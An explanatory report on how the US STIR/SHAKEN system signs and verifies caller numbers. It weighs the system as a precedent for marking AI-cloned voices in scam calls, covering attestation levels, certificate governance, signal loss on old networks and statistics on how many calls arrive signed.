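# Caller attestation in US telephony (STIR/SHAKEN) as a precedent for marking AI-generated voice calls

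## Faked caller numbers, cloned voices and what a mark can prove

Caller ID spoofing means making a call display a number that the caller has no right to use. The main technical defense against it in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which phone companies cryptographically sign a call to vouch for the number it displays. Federal rules have required the companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 30, 2021. Spoofed and fraudulent calls continue, and scammers can now fake voices too, using voice clones, which are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. One proposal for dealing with clones is similar to STIR/SHAKEN. It would attach a mark to the audio so that whoever receives it can tell where it came from. STIR/SHAKEN's record is decent evidence of how well an audio mark would work, but only to the extent that the two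 marks prove similar things.

### Why a caller could pick the number

To place a call, the calling side sends a short message with the number it wants to reach and the number it is calling from. Each company along the route passes the message on, and the last one shows the calling number to the person who answers. The traditional design had no step for checking that the calling number was correct.

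For a long time this mattered little. A household's local phone company filled in the calling number, and the household could not change it. A larger customer, such as an office with hundreds of extensions behind one digital trunk line, ran its own switch, which sent the phone company the number to show. Anyone with such a line could enter any number, and some debt collectors, police and private investigators did. But the lines were expensive and the equipment took expertise, so few people could do this.

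Internet calling removed the expense of faking a caller's number. On September 1, 2004, a Californian company, Star38.com, launched the first mainstream US service for spoofing calls from a web page. It stopped in 2005, by which time a handful of similar sites had appeared. Free switchboard software can now fake numbers from an ordinary computer, and some internet phone companies let customers type the displayed number into a settings page. Wholesale carriers often accept whatever number arrives because their customers are other phone companies, whose own subscribers' numbers have to show. Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014) described the problem in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. They wrote that connecting internet calling to the old network had made caller ID less trustworthy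 by giving attackers "new and inexpensive tools".

A faked number can also put a false name on the screen. Many US phone companies transmit only the number, and the receiving company looks up the name in a database. Some handsets show the name saved in the owner's address book. A scammer who fakes a daughter's number may therefore get her name onto her mother's screen without faking the name separately.

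Phone companies can't block every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from, because some of those calls are honest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephony, counts some of them as permissible spoofing, although "spoofing" on its own usually implies that the caller has no right to the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, gives the standard example of a business that shows its main contact number instead of one it uses only for outgoing calls. Until August 2011, The New York Times sent the number 111-111-1111 with every call from its offices, so that call logs would not show reporters' extensions and lead back to anonymous sources.

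The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids misleading caller ID when the aim is to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, but a phone switch cannot detect intent. *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that unwanted calls were still consistently among the top consumer complaints to federal regulators and that many robocallers sent false numbers. A phone company can know whether its own customer has a right to the displayed number, and STIR/SHAKEN passes that information along with the call.

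### A family-emergency call, taken apart

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman. A man then came on the line, said he was the daughter's lawyer and asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, he warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, or her daughter's credit would suffer. She withdrew the cash, put it in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house. In another call, a supposed relative of the injured woman said the unborn baby had died and demanded $30,000 more. The family discovered the fraud when the real daughter, on her lunch break, texted her son, who had been with Brightwell, his grandmother, the whole time.

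The number, the voice and the story each did some of the work here, and it helps to ask how much.

Accounts of the Dover scam disagree about which number the call came from. The Independent reports that it appeared to come from the daughter's own number. In FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said the authorities had taken her phone, which explained why she was calling from a different one. Either version works as a scam, because the caller can spoof a familiar number or explain away an unfamiliar one. Sometimes the number does nothing to make the scam convincing. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, took from an unknown number in May. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter,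 and over the next five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico.

The voice convinces the victim within moments. Del Mastro heard a burst of panic and "I love you, mom" before the sound cut off; the rest of the call was a man barking orders. The audio needed for a clone is easy to get. Arshad cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an 85 percent match to the speaker. She also cites a Consumer Reports assessment of six cloning products, four of which only required users to tick a box saying they had the right to copy a voice. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) had already warned of short audio clips of a loved one in a crisis, and Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) reported another warning this June.

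Still, detectives had not publicly confirmed that anyone used AI on Brightwell. The evidence for a cloned voice is the family's certainty that it sounded right. That certainty is weaker evidence than it seems, because people were apparently just as sure before voice clones existed.

The Justice Department's *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational “Grandparent Scam”* describes the older version of the scam. Call centers in the Dominican Republic made their calls appear to come from inside the United States. "Openers" rang elderly Americans and posed as a grandchild or other close relative, and "closers" took over as the lawyer, police officer or court official. Dispatchers then sent couriers for the cash. The story was often a car accident, and one variant involved a pregnant woman who later miscarried, nearly the same story Brightwell heard.

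A second case, in the Justice Department's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, involved over 400 victims with an average age of 84 and losses of more than $5 million. Managers allegedly gave the openers a script and kept a scoreboard of earnings. A third case, in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026), ran from call centers around Montreal between 2021 and 2024. Its callers often claimed that a "gag order" barred the victim from telling anyone.

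None of the three announcements mentions AI. They contain allegations, not verdicts, but if they are broadly right, human callers reading from a script took millions of dollars from people who thought they were talking to family. Voice cloning improves a scam that already worked, but these cases cannot show by how much.

The scammer's story also helps the fraud in ways that a faked number or cloned voice cannot. The Federal Trade Commission's consumer guide *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists urgency, secrecy and often a fake authority figure as recurring elements. Secrecy keeps the victim away from a bank clerk or relative who might spot the fraud. The authority figure shortens the time a cloned voice has to converse with someone who knows the real person well. Once a fake lawyer takes the phone, the victim is listening to a stranger and has no remembered voice to compare with his.

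### What the FBI's figures cover

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the usual measure of scale. It counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. People aged 60 and over accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses.

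The $893 million in losses covers more than cloned-voice phone calls. The label "AI related" means only that the information in the complaint refers to AI, not that an investigator found any, and it also covers chatbots, fake profiles and doctored video. Investment fraud makes up $632 million, or 71 percent. The FBI says scammers in these schemes use AI to run thousands of text conversations at once, or to put a celebrity's face and voice into a promotional video. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest kind, typically starts with a text message, a social media contact, an advertisement or a dating app and then moves to a messaging platform.

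The report does not divide its AI figures into phone and online fraud, so the phone share can only be estimated roughly. The categories that best fit a phone call are tech support, government impersonation, romance and confidence fraud, business email compromise (where a cloned executive may ask for a wire transfer), extortion, and phishing, which together total about $89 million. The breakdown by crime type also falls about $95 million short of the $893 million AI total, for reasons the FBI does not explain. Even if phone calls accounted for all of both amounts, they would make up only about a fifth of the total. The real share is probably well below that, since much of this fraud is carried out by email and chat. The FBI gives losses of just over $5 million for "distress" scams, the category that fits Brightwell.

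These are reported losses, and many victims never report. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that scams cost American adults roughly $68 billion in 2025 and that 12 percent of the scams reported in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. Victims may also fail to notice that a voice is cloned. The FBI argues this from the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall, but the inference is weak because the gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI. Cloned-voice phone fraud does serious harm to its victims, but it makes up a small part of what the FBI counts as AI crime.

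### Four claims that a mark might make

If Brightwell's phone had shown a sign of verification as it rang, she might have taken it to mean any of four things. The differences between them matter for every proposal to mark calls or speech.

| Claim | Who could know it | Mark that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| This caller may use this number | The phone company that serves the caller | STIR/SHAKEN |
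| This is the named person | Someone who has checked who is speaking | Neither STIR/SHAKEN nor a watermark |
| This voice is synthetic | The maker of the speech generator | A watermark |
| This call is honest | The caller | None |

STIR/SHAKEN addresses the right to use a number and does not tell the person answering who is speaking. The company that signs the call adds an attestation, graded A, B or C, which the FCC describes as the level of knowledge the company asserts about its direct customer's identity and that customer's right to the number. That customer is the account holder, which may be a business with a thousand callers. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies that pass an A-level attestation to a consumer's phone to send verified identity information too, which implies that the attestation alone does not provide it.

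Even a perfectly reliable caller number would not identify the person calling. In a SIM swap, a criminal tricks a mobile company into moving a victim's service to the criminal's phone. Calls from that phone would show the victim's real number, and the company's records would confirm it. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swaps in 2025.

A watermark is an inaudible signal that a speech generator adds to its audio and a matching detector can find. It can help establish only whether the voice is synthetic. Finding the signal is good evidence that a participating generator made the speech, but finding nothing doesn't show that the speaker is human, because the generator may not add a mark or the phone line may have damaged it.

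Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed statement of where a recording or call came from. Anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since, but they have to trust the signer that it was true. STIR/SHAKEN applies signed provenance to phone numbers. For audio, the signed statement is usually attached to a file, and an ordinary phone call transmits only the sound, so the statement doesn't reach the listener.

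A synthetic voice does not prove fraud either. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use one to phone a relative, and the FBI notes that making or distributing synthetic content is not inherently illegal. According to the charges, the openers in the Dominican call centers did the impersonating themselves, so a watermark detector would correctly have found nothing in their calls, even though victims were packing cash into envelopes. The FTC advises people to distrust the voice, hang up and call the relative on a number they already know is right. This checks whether the relative is really in trouble, and it does not require a mark.

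News accounts differ on whether the scammers who called Brightwell spoofed her daughter's number. If they did, call signatures might have exposed the spoofing, provided that every phone company on the route took part and the last one acted on the result. If they used their own number and claimed that the daughter's phone had been confiscated, the call could have properly carried an A-level attestation. A watermark could have helped only in the opening seconds, and only if the daughter's voice was a clone from a generator that adds watermarks. After that, Brightwell was talking to the supposed lawyer, and if he was a live man speaking in his own voice, there would have been no synthetic speech for a detector to find.

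## How a US phone call is signed and checked

Suppose a woman in Tampa phones her mother in Ocala. The daughter's phone company, the originating provider, has her account on file and gave her the number she is calling from. The mother's phone company, the terminating provider, doesn't know either fact, so it relies on what the daughter's company signs.

STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that wrote general protocols for signing calls. ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, and the SIP Forum, an industry association, then developed SHAKEN, which standardizes how phone companies use those protocols. Unless they have an exemption, phone companies must follow SHAKEN's main technical standard, ATIS-1000074, and two governance standards under FCC rules.

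### Building and signing the token

The daughter's call starts with a set-up message in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which internet-based phone networks use to begin calls. The message has a From field for the calling number, a To field for the number she dialed, and a date. *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018), also known as RFC 8224, sets out what her phone company has to do before it signs. The company checks that it has authority to sign for the number in the From field. It then authenticates the caller, for example with the credentials her phone used to register on the network, and checks that the date is accurate, ideally to within sixty seconds. A company without authority over the number must not sign, but it may still pass the call along.

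If everything is in order, the company builds a short piece of structured text called a PASSporT, or personal assertion token. Wendt and Peterson (2018) defined the basic format in *PASSporT*, which is RFC 8225. Wendt and Barnes (2019) added the attestation and the origin identifier in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension*, which is RFC 8588. An invented token for the daughter's call would have these main fields:

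| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `orig` | 18135550142 | The calling number. Nobody can swap in another number without breaking the signature. |
| `dest` | 13525550167 | The called number. It hinders anyone who copies the token into a call to someone else. |
| `iat` | 1790863200 | The time of the call, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on October 1, 2026). It stops anyone from reusing an old token. |
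| `attest` | A | The attestation level. Because it is inside the signed text, nobody can raise a B to an A along the way. |
| `origid` | 7c1f0b52-3e94-4d0a-9b6e-2f8d15a4c3e7 | The origin identifier, a code for where the call entered the company's network. It blocks no attack, but it helps with traceback. |
| `x5u` | certs.example.com/phoneco.cer | The address of the signing company's certificate. It prevents anonymous signing, because the certificate names the company. |

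A few more fields give the type of token and the signing method.

The company then puts the fields in a fixed order, removes all spaces and writes both phone numbers as plain digits with the country code. These rules are strict because the signature fails if the two ends' versions of the text differ by a single character. Even one of the standards, RFC 8588, has a formatting error in its example token, which wrongly puts quotation marks around the time. Wendt and Barnes (2026) have drafted a replacement for the whole document mainly to remove them.

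Next the company encodes the text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, computes a short fingerprint of the string, called a hash, and signs the hash with its private key. The usual method is ES256, a standard elliptic-curve signature. The company puts the encoded text and the signature in the Identity header of the set-up message and passes the call to the next company.

The private key creates the token's signature, and the terminating provider uses the public key to check it. Anyone can read the token, because decoding it requires no key. The FCC misleadingly describes this step as "encrypting" the call information and says that the terminating provider uses a public key to "decrypt" it. Encrypting the information that way would not keep it secret, since anyone can download the public key.

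Every company on the route can read who is calling whom, as it already could from the set-up message. The origin identifier, however, adds new information. If a company used the same identifier for every call through a gateway, the companies receiving those calls could tell which callers shared that gateway. Wendt and Barnes therefore recommend a new identifier for each call, generated so that only the company that created it can link it to other identifiers.

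### What a company must know to give an A, B or C

The daughter's company gave her call an A, or full attestation. According to the FCC's summary of ATIS-1000074, a company may do this when it meets three conditions:

1. It is responsible for originating the call onto the IP network.
2. It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer.
3. It has verified that the customer is associated with the number used for the call.

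A company that meets the first two conditions but not the last may give a B, or partial attestation. A company that has no relationship with whoever started the call, typically a gateway provider bringing in a call from abroad, must give a C, or gateway attestation. The standard also permits a C whenever a company can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

These grades measure what the signing company knows, not how dangerous the call is. A company that gives an A claims to know that the number isn't spoofed, while a B or a C means only that it doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing. For example, an office might get its numbers from one phone company and place its outgoing calls through another. The second company knows the office but did not assign the numbers, so it would normally give the calls a B, even though the office is entitled to use those numbers.

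ATIS's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities with Multi-Homing* (2021) calls the office's problem an attestation knowledge gap and looks at ways to close it. One is a delegate certificate, which the company that assigned the numbers issues to the office. The office shows it to the company that places its calls, and that company can then check cryptographically that the office has a right to the numbers, even though another company assigned them. Another option is a central database of who holds which number.

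The "customer" in these conditions can also be a reseller rather than the caller. Many phone companies sell service through resellers, who may sell it on to other resellers. The originating provider can then know its customer well without knowing who is making the call.

The biggest gap is in the condition about the number, because ATIS-1000074 leaves it "up to service provider policy" to decide what counts as a legitimate right to use one. A note in the standard mentions a business agreement, or evidence that the customer has access to the number, as possible grounds, and adds that a company's reputation may depend on how rigorous the company is. The daughter's case is easy, because her company assigned her number and can look it up. In harder cases, one company might ask for documents and another might accept a customer's promise to use only its own numbers, but the `attest` field would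 contain an A either way. The FCC believes that some companies have read this passage too broadly, and many calls have carried an A they should not have had.

### What the mother's company checks

When the call reaches the mother's company, the company's equipment reads the Identity header and confirms that it supports this type of token. It gets the certificate of the daughter's company from the address in the header, or uses a copy saved from an earlier call. It checks that the call is recent, again with sixty seconds as the recommended limit, and that the certificate was valid at the time. Finally, it uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature.

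For that test, the company must take the calling number from the set-up message, not from the token, because the number in the message is the one that will appear on the mother's screen. If the company checked only that the token was intact, a scammer could attach a genuine token for his own number to a call that displayed the daughter's number.

Suppose instead that the scammer tries a replay attack. He tricks the daughter into calling him, copies the token from her call and attaches it to a call to her mother that shows the daughter's number. The token was for a call to his number, so the signature check fails if he puts the mother's number in the To field. The token also goes out of date after about a minute. If he repeats a call to the same number within that minute, the receiving company can catch him by keeping a record of recent calls and rejecting duplicates.

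His one other option is to leave his own number in the To field and route the call to the mother anyway. The signature would be valid, and the mismatch between his number and hers would look like ordinary call forwarding. Wendt and Peterson advise the receiving company to check that the called number in the token belongs to the intended recipient, but Peterson and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide whether a given mismatch is legitimate, because honest calls get forwarded too. The time limit makes this kind of replay harder, especially for a scammer making thousands of calls, but doesn't prevent it.

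A legitimate signature can also fail the check, for example because some networks change the date in the set-up message as it passes through. The receiving company may then use the time inside the token instead, if that time is recent. An earlier IETF signing standard, from 2006, was much more prone to such failures because it covered more of the set-up message, including parts that companies along the route commonly altered. It also handled telephone numbers poorly, and Peterson and colleagues did not believe that anyone had ever deployed it. The current signature covers fewer fields, partly to avoid these failures.

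Anyone who handles the call can delete the Identity header, and the call then arrives unsigned. This doesn't let a scammer forge a valid signature, but it means the mother's phone company can conclude less from a missing one. Many honest calls also lose their signatures on older non-IP networks, which cannot carry them (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025, *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*).

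### Why the mother's company trusts the key

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the token. Anyone can generate a key pair in a moment, so the mother's phone company also needs evidence that this pair belongs to a real phone company. The certificate provides that evidence, and several organizations vouch for the certificate.

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the rules for who may obtain certificates and on what grounds they can lose them, and it selects a Policy Administrator to apply those rules. The Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, approves the Certification Authorities (11 in April 2026) that issue certificates. It also gives each eligible phone company a service provider token, a credential that the company shows to a Certification Authority to get a certificate. This token is unrelated to the token in a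 call. Another ATIS standard, *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2025), gives the detailed procedures for governance and certificate management.

When the daughter's call arrives, her mother's phone company checks that the signature matches the key in the certificate, that a Certification Authority issued the certificate, and that the Policy Administrator approved that authority. These checks work even if the two phone companies have never dealt with each other.

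STI-GA's *STIGA Board Policy Decision Binder* (2025) lists what a phone company needs in order to get a service provider token:

- a current Form 499-A, which reports its revenue, on file with the FCC
- an Operating Company Number, a code that identifies it within the industry
- a certification to the FCC that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the rules on robocall mitigation, along with a listing in the FCC's database

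Slightly different conditions apply to the organizations that manage toll-free numbers. These conditions establish that a company exists on paper and has made the required filings, but not that it is honest. The FCC considers them too weak to keep bad companies out.

Certificates expire, so a company must periodically present its service provider token to get new ones. The company also signs an agreement to follow the standards, including those on attestation, and the Governance Authority may revoke its token if it breaks the agreement. A company that loses its token this way can appeal to the FCC, though none had done so by May 2026.

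Some phone companies hire a specialist to run the signing software. The rules summarized in the Federal Register (2025) allow this, but the phone company must still decide the attestation level and use its own certificate. Otherwise one contractor's name could appear on calls from dozens of companies, and it would be hard to tell from a bad signature which company was responsible.

In the example that Peterson and colleagues use to explain RFC 8224, the signing company's certificate covers a block of 1,000 numbers, and the receiving company checks that the caller's number falls inside it. An ordinary US certificate identifies the phone company by its code and does not list any numbers. The mother's company can therefore use the certificate to confirm which company signed, but not whether that company was entitled to sign for the daughter's number. For that it relies on the attestation, which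 it cannot check from the call. According to Wendt and Barnes, the receiving company compares the two phone numbers and the time with the set-up message, but accepts the attestation and the origin identifier from the signer without comparing them with anything.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If all the checks succeed, the mother's phone company knows which phone company signed the calling number, the called number and the time, and that nobody has changed them since. It also knows what the signing company claims to know about its customer. This is useful evidence that it didn't have before STIR/SHAKEN, but it doesn't establish that the daughter is on the line.

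The signature does not cover any name sent with the call. IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025), a draft proposal for extending the system, argues that when a business calls, STIR mainly authenticates the number or the responsible network provider, and does not fully validate who holds the right to the number or how that right was checked. VESPER would add a signed link between a number and its vetted holder.

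The signature doesn't cover the audio either. The daughter's phone company signs the set-up message before anyone speaks, so the signature would be the same whether the call then carried her voice, a recording or a clone. RFC 8224 has one provision about audio. If the equipment at both ends encrypts the audio using a method called DTLS-SRTP, the signature also covers a fingerprint of the encryption key. A scammer who had copied the daughter's token could then make her mother's phone ring but could not exchange audio, because he would not have the matching key. Calls that don't use DTLS-SRTP lack this protection. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, writing that there is little purpose in establishing who placed a call without a comparable assurance about the communication that follows. Even that assurance would concern only where the sound came from, so a cloned voice played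 through the daughter's own phone line would pass.

The system does not check the caller's purpose. A scammer who rents a number under his real name can meet all three conditions for an A-level attestation. Peterson and colleagues advise anyone building on their standard not to assume that a call with a valid signature is a good one.

### Labels, blocked calls and tracebacks

RFC 8224 does not specify what a phone company should do with the result. The mother's company could let the call through marked as verified, label it as likely spam or block it. Phone companies combine the result with other information in call analytics, software that estimates whether a call is unwanted. A valid A from a company whose calls rarely draw complaints might count in a call's favor, while a C on a call from abroad that displays a local number might count against it.

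A phone company risks legal liability if it blocks the wrong calls. A draft FCC order (2020) would protect terminating providers from that liability if they used reasonable analytics to identify unwanted calls and those analytics took STIR/SHAKEN information into account. It would also protect companies that blocked traffic from another phone company that negligently or deliberately kept letting unwanted calls through. Companies that blocked calls would have to name a single point of contact for sorting out mistakes.

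Many honest calls get a grade below A, so blocking every call without an A would cause harm. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C and that phone companies might then unjustly block them or mark them as spam. Phone companies must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centers, and they may not block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful.

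Each signature identifies the company that made it, so the designers hoped that terminating providers would learn over time which companies signed honest calls and which signed fraudulent ones, and use those reputations to decide how to treat each company's calls. A company that risked having its traffic blocked would have a reason to choose its customers carefully. This only works over many calls. Peterson and colleagues note that there is "no magic way" to tell a good signer from a bad one by inspecting a single call.

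Signatures can also help with a traceback, in which investigators follow an illegal call back through the companies that carried it. Without a signature, they have to ask the terminating provider which company handed it the call, ask that company the same question, and continue until they reach the source. With a signature, they can go straight to the company that signed the call. If a fraudulent call showed the daughter's number with an A attestation, they could ask that company why it had vouched for the caller.

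The origin identifier then narrows the search within the signer's network, perhaps to a particular customer or gateway. Only the signing company can interpret the identifier, so this step depends on the company keeping adequate records and answering the request. For a call from abroad, the signature usually leads to the US gateway provider that brought the call in, and the identifier to the place where it entered that provider's network. To trace the call further, investigators need help from the foreign company that sent it.

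## The rollout since 2019 and the calls that still arrive unsigned

A signature helps the terminating provider only if it is still attached when the call arrives, and in the United States it often isn't. In September 2025, more than four years after the main signing deadline, one vendor's customers found a signature on 38 percent of the calls they received. By August 2026, the figure had risen to about 55 percent. Much of the shortfall seems to come from older network links that cannot carry a signature, and Congress and the FCC largely left those links alone.

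### Deadlines and exemptions

In December 2019, Congress passed the Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act, which directed the FCC to make phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN on the IP parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. For the non-IP parts, the Act required only "reasonable measures" toward an effective alternative. Companies that relied heavily on non-IP equipment could delay even those measures until a suitable method existed and was reasonably available.

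The Act also let the FCC grant extra time in cases of undue hardship. In 2020 the agency gave companies with 100,000 or fewer lines until June 30, 2023, so the 2021 deadline applied mainly to large companies. It later found that small companies without their own network facilities were likely sources of illegal robocalls, and it moved their deadline up a year, to June 30, 2022.

The FCC later extended the signing duty to companies further along the route. Gateway providers, added in May 2022, had until June 30, 2023 to comply. In March 2023 the FCC added the first intermediate company on a domestic route, which must sign any unsigned internet call it receives directly from the originating provider.

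Two hardship extensions remain, and few companies use either. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) kept one for companies that cannot get the service provider token needed for a certificate, and another for small companies that originate calls by satellite using US numbers. By May 2026 only nine companies had claimed the satellite extension. The FCC found 338 claims to the token extension, about 3 percent of the filings in its robocall database, and judged most of them poorly justified. In 272 of them, the company said it did not control the necessary network equipment, which is grounds for a different exemption. The agency has proposed ending the token extension and asked whether to end the satellite one too.

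The exemption for companies without their own equipment covers many resellers, but their calls can still be signed, because the wholesale company that puts those calls on the network is supposed to sign them. The larger gap comes from the continuing extension for non-IP networks, which has no end date and affects calls even from companies that follow all the rules.

### How one old link removes a signature

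Suppose that the daughter's phone company in Tampa and the mother's in Ocala both run modern IP networks, but the call passes through two wholesale carriers that connect to each other over an older link. The link uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call a repeating time slot on a shared line. Networks of this kind often set up calls with a protocol called Signaling System No. 7 instead of SIP. The signature disappears in four steps:

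1. The daughter's company signs the call, gives it an A and puts the token in the Identity header of the SIP set-up message.
2. The first wholesale carrier translates the message into the older format. The two phone numbers have a place in that format, but the Identity header does not, so the token stays behind.
3. The second wholesale carrier translates the message back into SIP. It can fill in the phone numbers again, but it cannot recreate the signature, because only the daughter's company has the private key.
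4. The mother's company receives what looks like an ordinary internet call without a signature. Nothing in the message shows whether a link removed the signature or nobody ever signed the call.

A small share of old links can therefore remove a large share of signatures. If one handover in five used an old link and a typical call involved three handovers, a signature would survive about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are hypothetical, and real old links are not spread evenly, but a company can't fix the problem by upgrading only its own network, because signatures can still be lost at handovers elsewhere.

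Some phone companies still exchange calls over old TDM links even when both use IP, partly for financial and regulatory reasons. Wholesale carriers often send a call by the cheapest available route, regardless of its technology. In a February 2026 statement, the FCC said that its rules on what phone companies pay one another for handling calls may encourage them to keep using TDM networks.

A company might also choose an old link because it removes signatures. TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, asks in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) whether some companies route calls this way to "launder their identity". ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, and others told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately routed this way to avoid blocking. This is plausible but hard to verify from the outside, because a dishonest company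 and one trying to save money could use the same link.

### How many calls arrive signed

The two main sets of figures count different calls. TransNexus measures the calls that its customers receive from other phone companies. TNS, which sells call analytics to carriers, compares traffic among the seven largest carriers with traffic among smaller ones. TNS (2026) lists the seven as Verizon, UScellular, T-Mobile, Lumen, Comcast, Charter and AT&T.

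| Source | Calls counted | Period | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransNexus | Received by its customers | October 2024 | 49% |
| TransNexus | Received by its customers | July 2025 | 38.2% |
| TransNexus | Received by its customers | September 2025 | 38.0% |
| TransNexus | Received by its customers | August 2026 | 54.8% |
| TNS | Between the seven largest carriers | 2025 | 85% |
| TNS | Between smaller carriers | 2025 | 17.5% |

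TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025) gives the July figure and describes a steady decline since October 2024. The August 2026 figure, from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), is the highest the company has recorded. Some of the rise may reflect a change in whose calls TransNexus counted. Its data came from "well over a hundred" phone companies in September 2025 and from "hundreds" by August 2026. TNS found such a wide gap between large and small carriers that adding a few dozen customers of a different kind could move the average noticeably.

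Neither set of figures is a national average, and both firms sell products that are easier to sell if signatures are missing or unreliable. The exact numbers therefore warrant some caution, though both firms agree that many calls arrive unsigned.

The TNS figures also suggest that the largest carriers have stopped improving. TNS (2024) reported that 85 percent of calls between them already arrived signed in 2023, but only 17 percent of their calls to smaller carriers did. That 17 percent and the 17.5 percent for 2025 don't show a trend, because the 2025 figure covers calls between smaller carriers.

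Calls from internet-based phone lines are the least likely to pass the signature check. Among the largest carriers, 35 percent of these calls passed in 2025, compared with 85 percent of calls on mobile and traditional wired lines. Among smaller carriers, the figures were 13 and 21 percent. The gap is surprising at first, because a call from an internet line starts on the kind of network that can carry a signature. TNS blames patchy IP connections between smaller carriers. Another possible reason is that some internet phone companies don't sign their calls.

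Calls that lost their signatures in transit are hard to distinguish from calls that were never signed. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for phone companies that compete with the old incumbents, told the FCC that TDM equipment strips the signature from about 61 percent of signed calls. The FCC had earlier written that as many as 57.2 percent of calls that may have been signed arrive unsigned, a figure it got by subtracting TransNexus' share of calls arriving signed at the time, 42.8 percent, from 100. But this counts every call that arrives unsigned as one that lost its signature, even if nobody signed it. INCOMPAS' 61 percent is close to what the same subtraction would give for the summer of 2025, so it may have the same flaw.

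Some originating providers appear not to sign their calls. ZipDX, a conference-call company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65 percent of tracebacks, which suggests that about 35 percent had no signature from the start. Tracebacks follow suspicious calls, though, so the unsigned share is probably lower for ordinary calls.

The number of companies authorized to sign is also a poor guide to how many calls are signed. It reached a record 1,840 in September 2025, just as the share of signed calls fell to its lowest level in 18 months. TransNexus attributes the growth to an FCC order that made companies use their own certificates when they hire someone else to sign. Some of the new names may therefore belong to companies whose calls were already signed under another company's certificate, so the two figures don't establish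 that old links were removing the new companies' signatures.

Not all signed calls carry a strong attestation. In August 2026, 33.8 percent of all calls in TransNexus' data arrived with an A, which is a signed claim that the caller had a right to the number. Another 5.7 percent arrived with a B and 8.0 percent with a C. The three shares add up to 47.5 percent, about seven points below the overall figure for signed calls, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.

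### What a missing signature tells the receiving company

Some benefits of signing grow roughly in proportion to coverage. If twice as many calls arrive signed, investigators can go straight to the signing company for about twice as many. But blocking unsigned calls becomes reasonable only when almost every legitimate call is signed.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 calls are fraudulent and, generously, that all 30 arrive unsigned. If *f* is the fraudulent share of all calls and *s* is the share of honest calls that arrive signed, then the fraudulent share of unsigned calls is

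*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

With *f* at 3 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Honest calls that arrive signed | Honest calls that arrive unsigned, per 1,000 calls | Fraudulent share of unsigned calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 970 | 3% |
| 55% | About 437 | 6% |
| 85% | About 146 | 17% |
| 99% | About 10 | 76% |

If 55 percent of honest calls were signed, roughly the level TransNexus measured in August 2026, a company that blocked every unsigned call would stop 30 fraudulent calls and about 437 honest ones out of every thousand calls. A missing signature would raise the chance of fraud only from 3 percent to 6. Most of the improvement comes as coverage nears 100 percent. Even at 99 percent, about ten honest calls in every thousand would be blocked, which could be serious if one were from a hospital.

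The problem is worse than the table shows because many fraudulent calls are signed, often with an A-level attestation. Each of these calls makes a missing signature a weaker sign of fraud.

Incomplete coverage also weakens the incentive to sign. A company pays to sign its customers' calls, but whether the signatures arrive depends on carriers it may never deal with. The FCC says that lost signatures in many cases cancel out the value of this investment and lead to honest calls being blocked or labeled as spam. Scammers lose little by sending unsigned calls, because so many honest calls also arrive unsigned.

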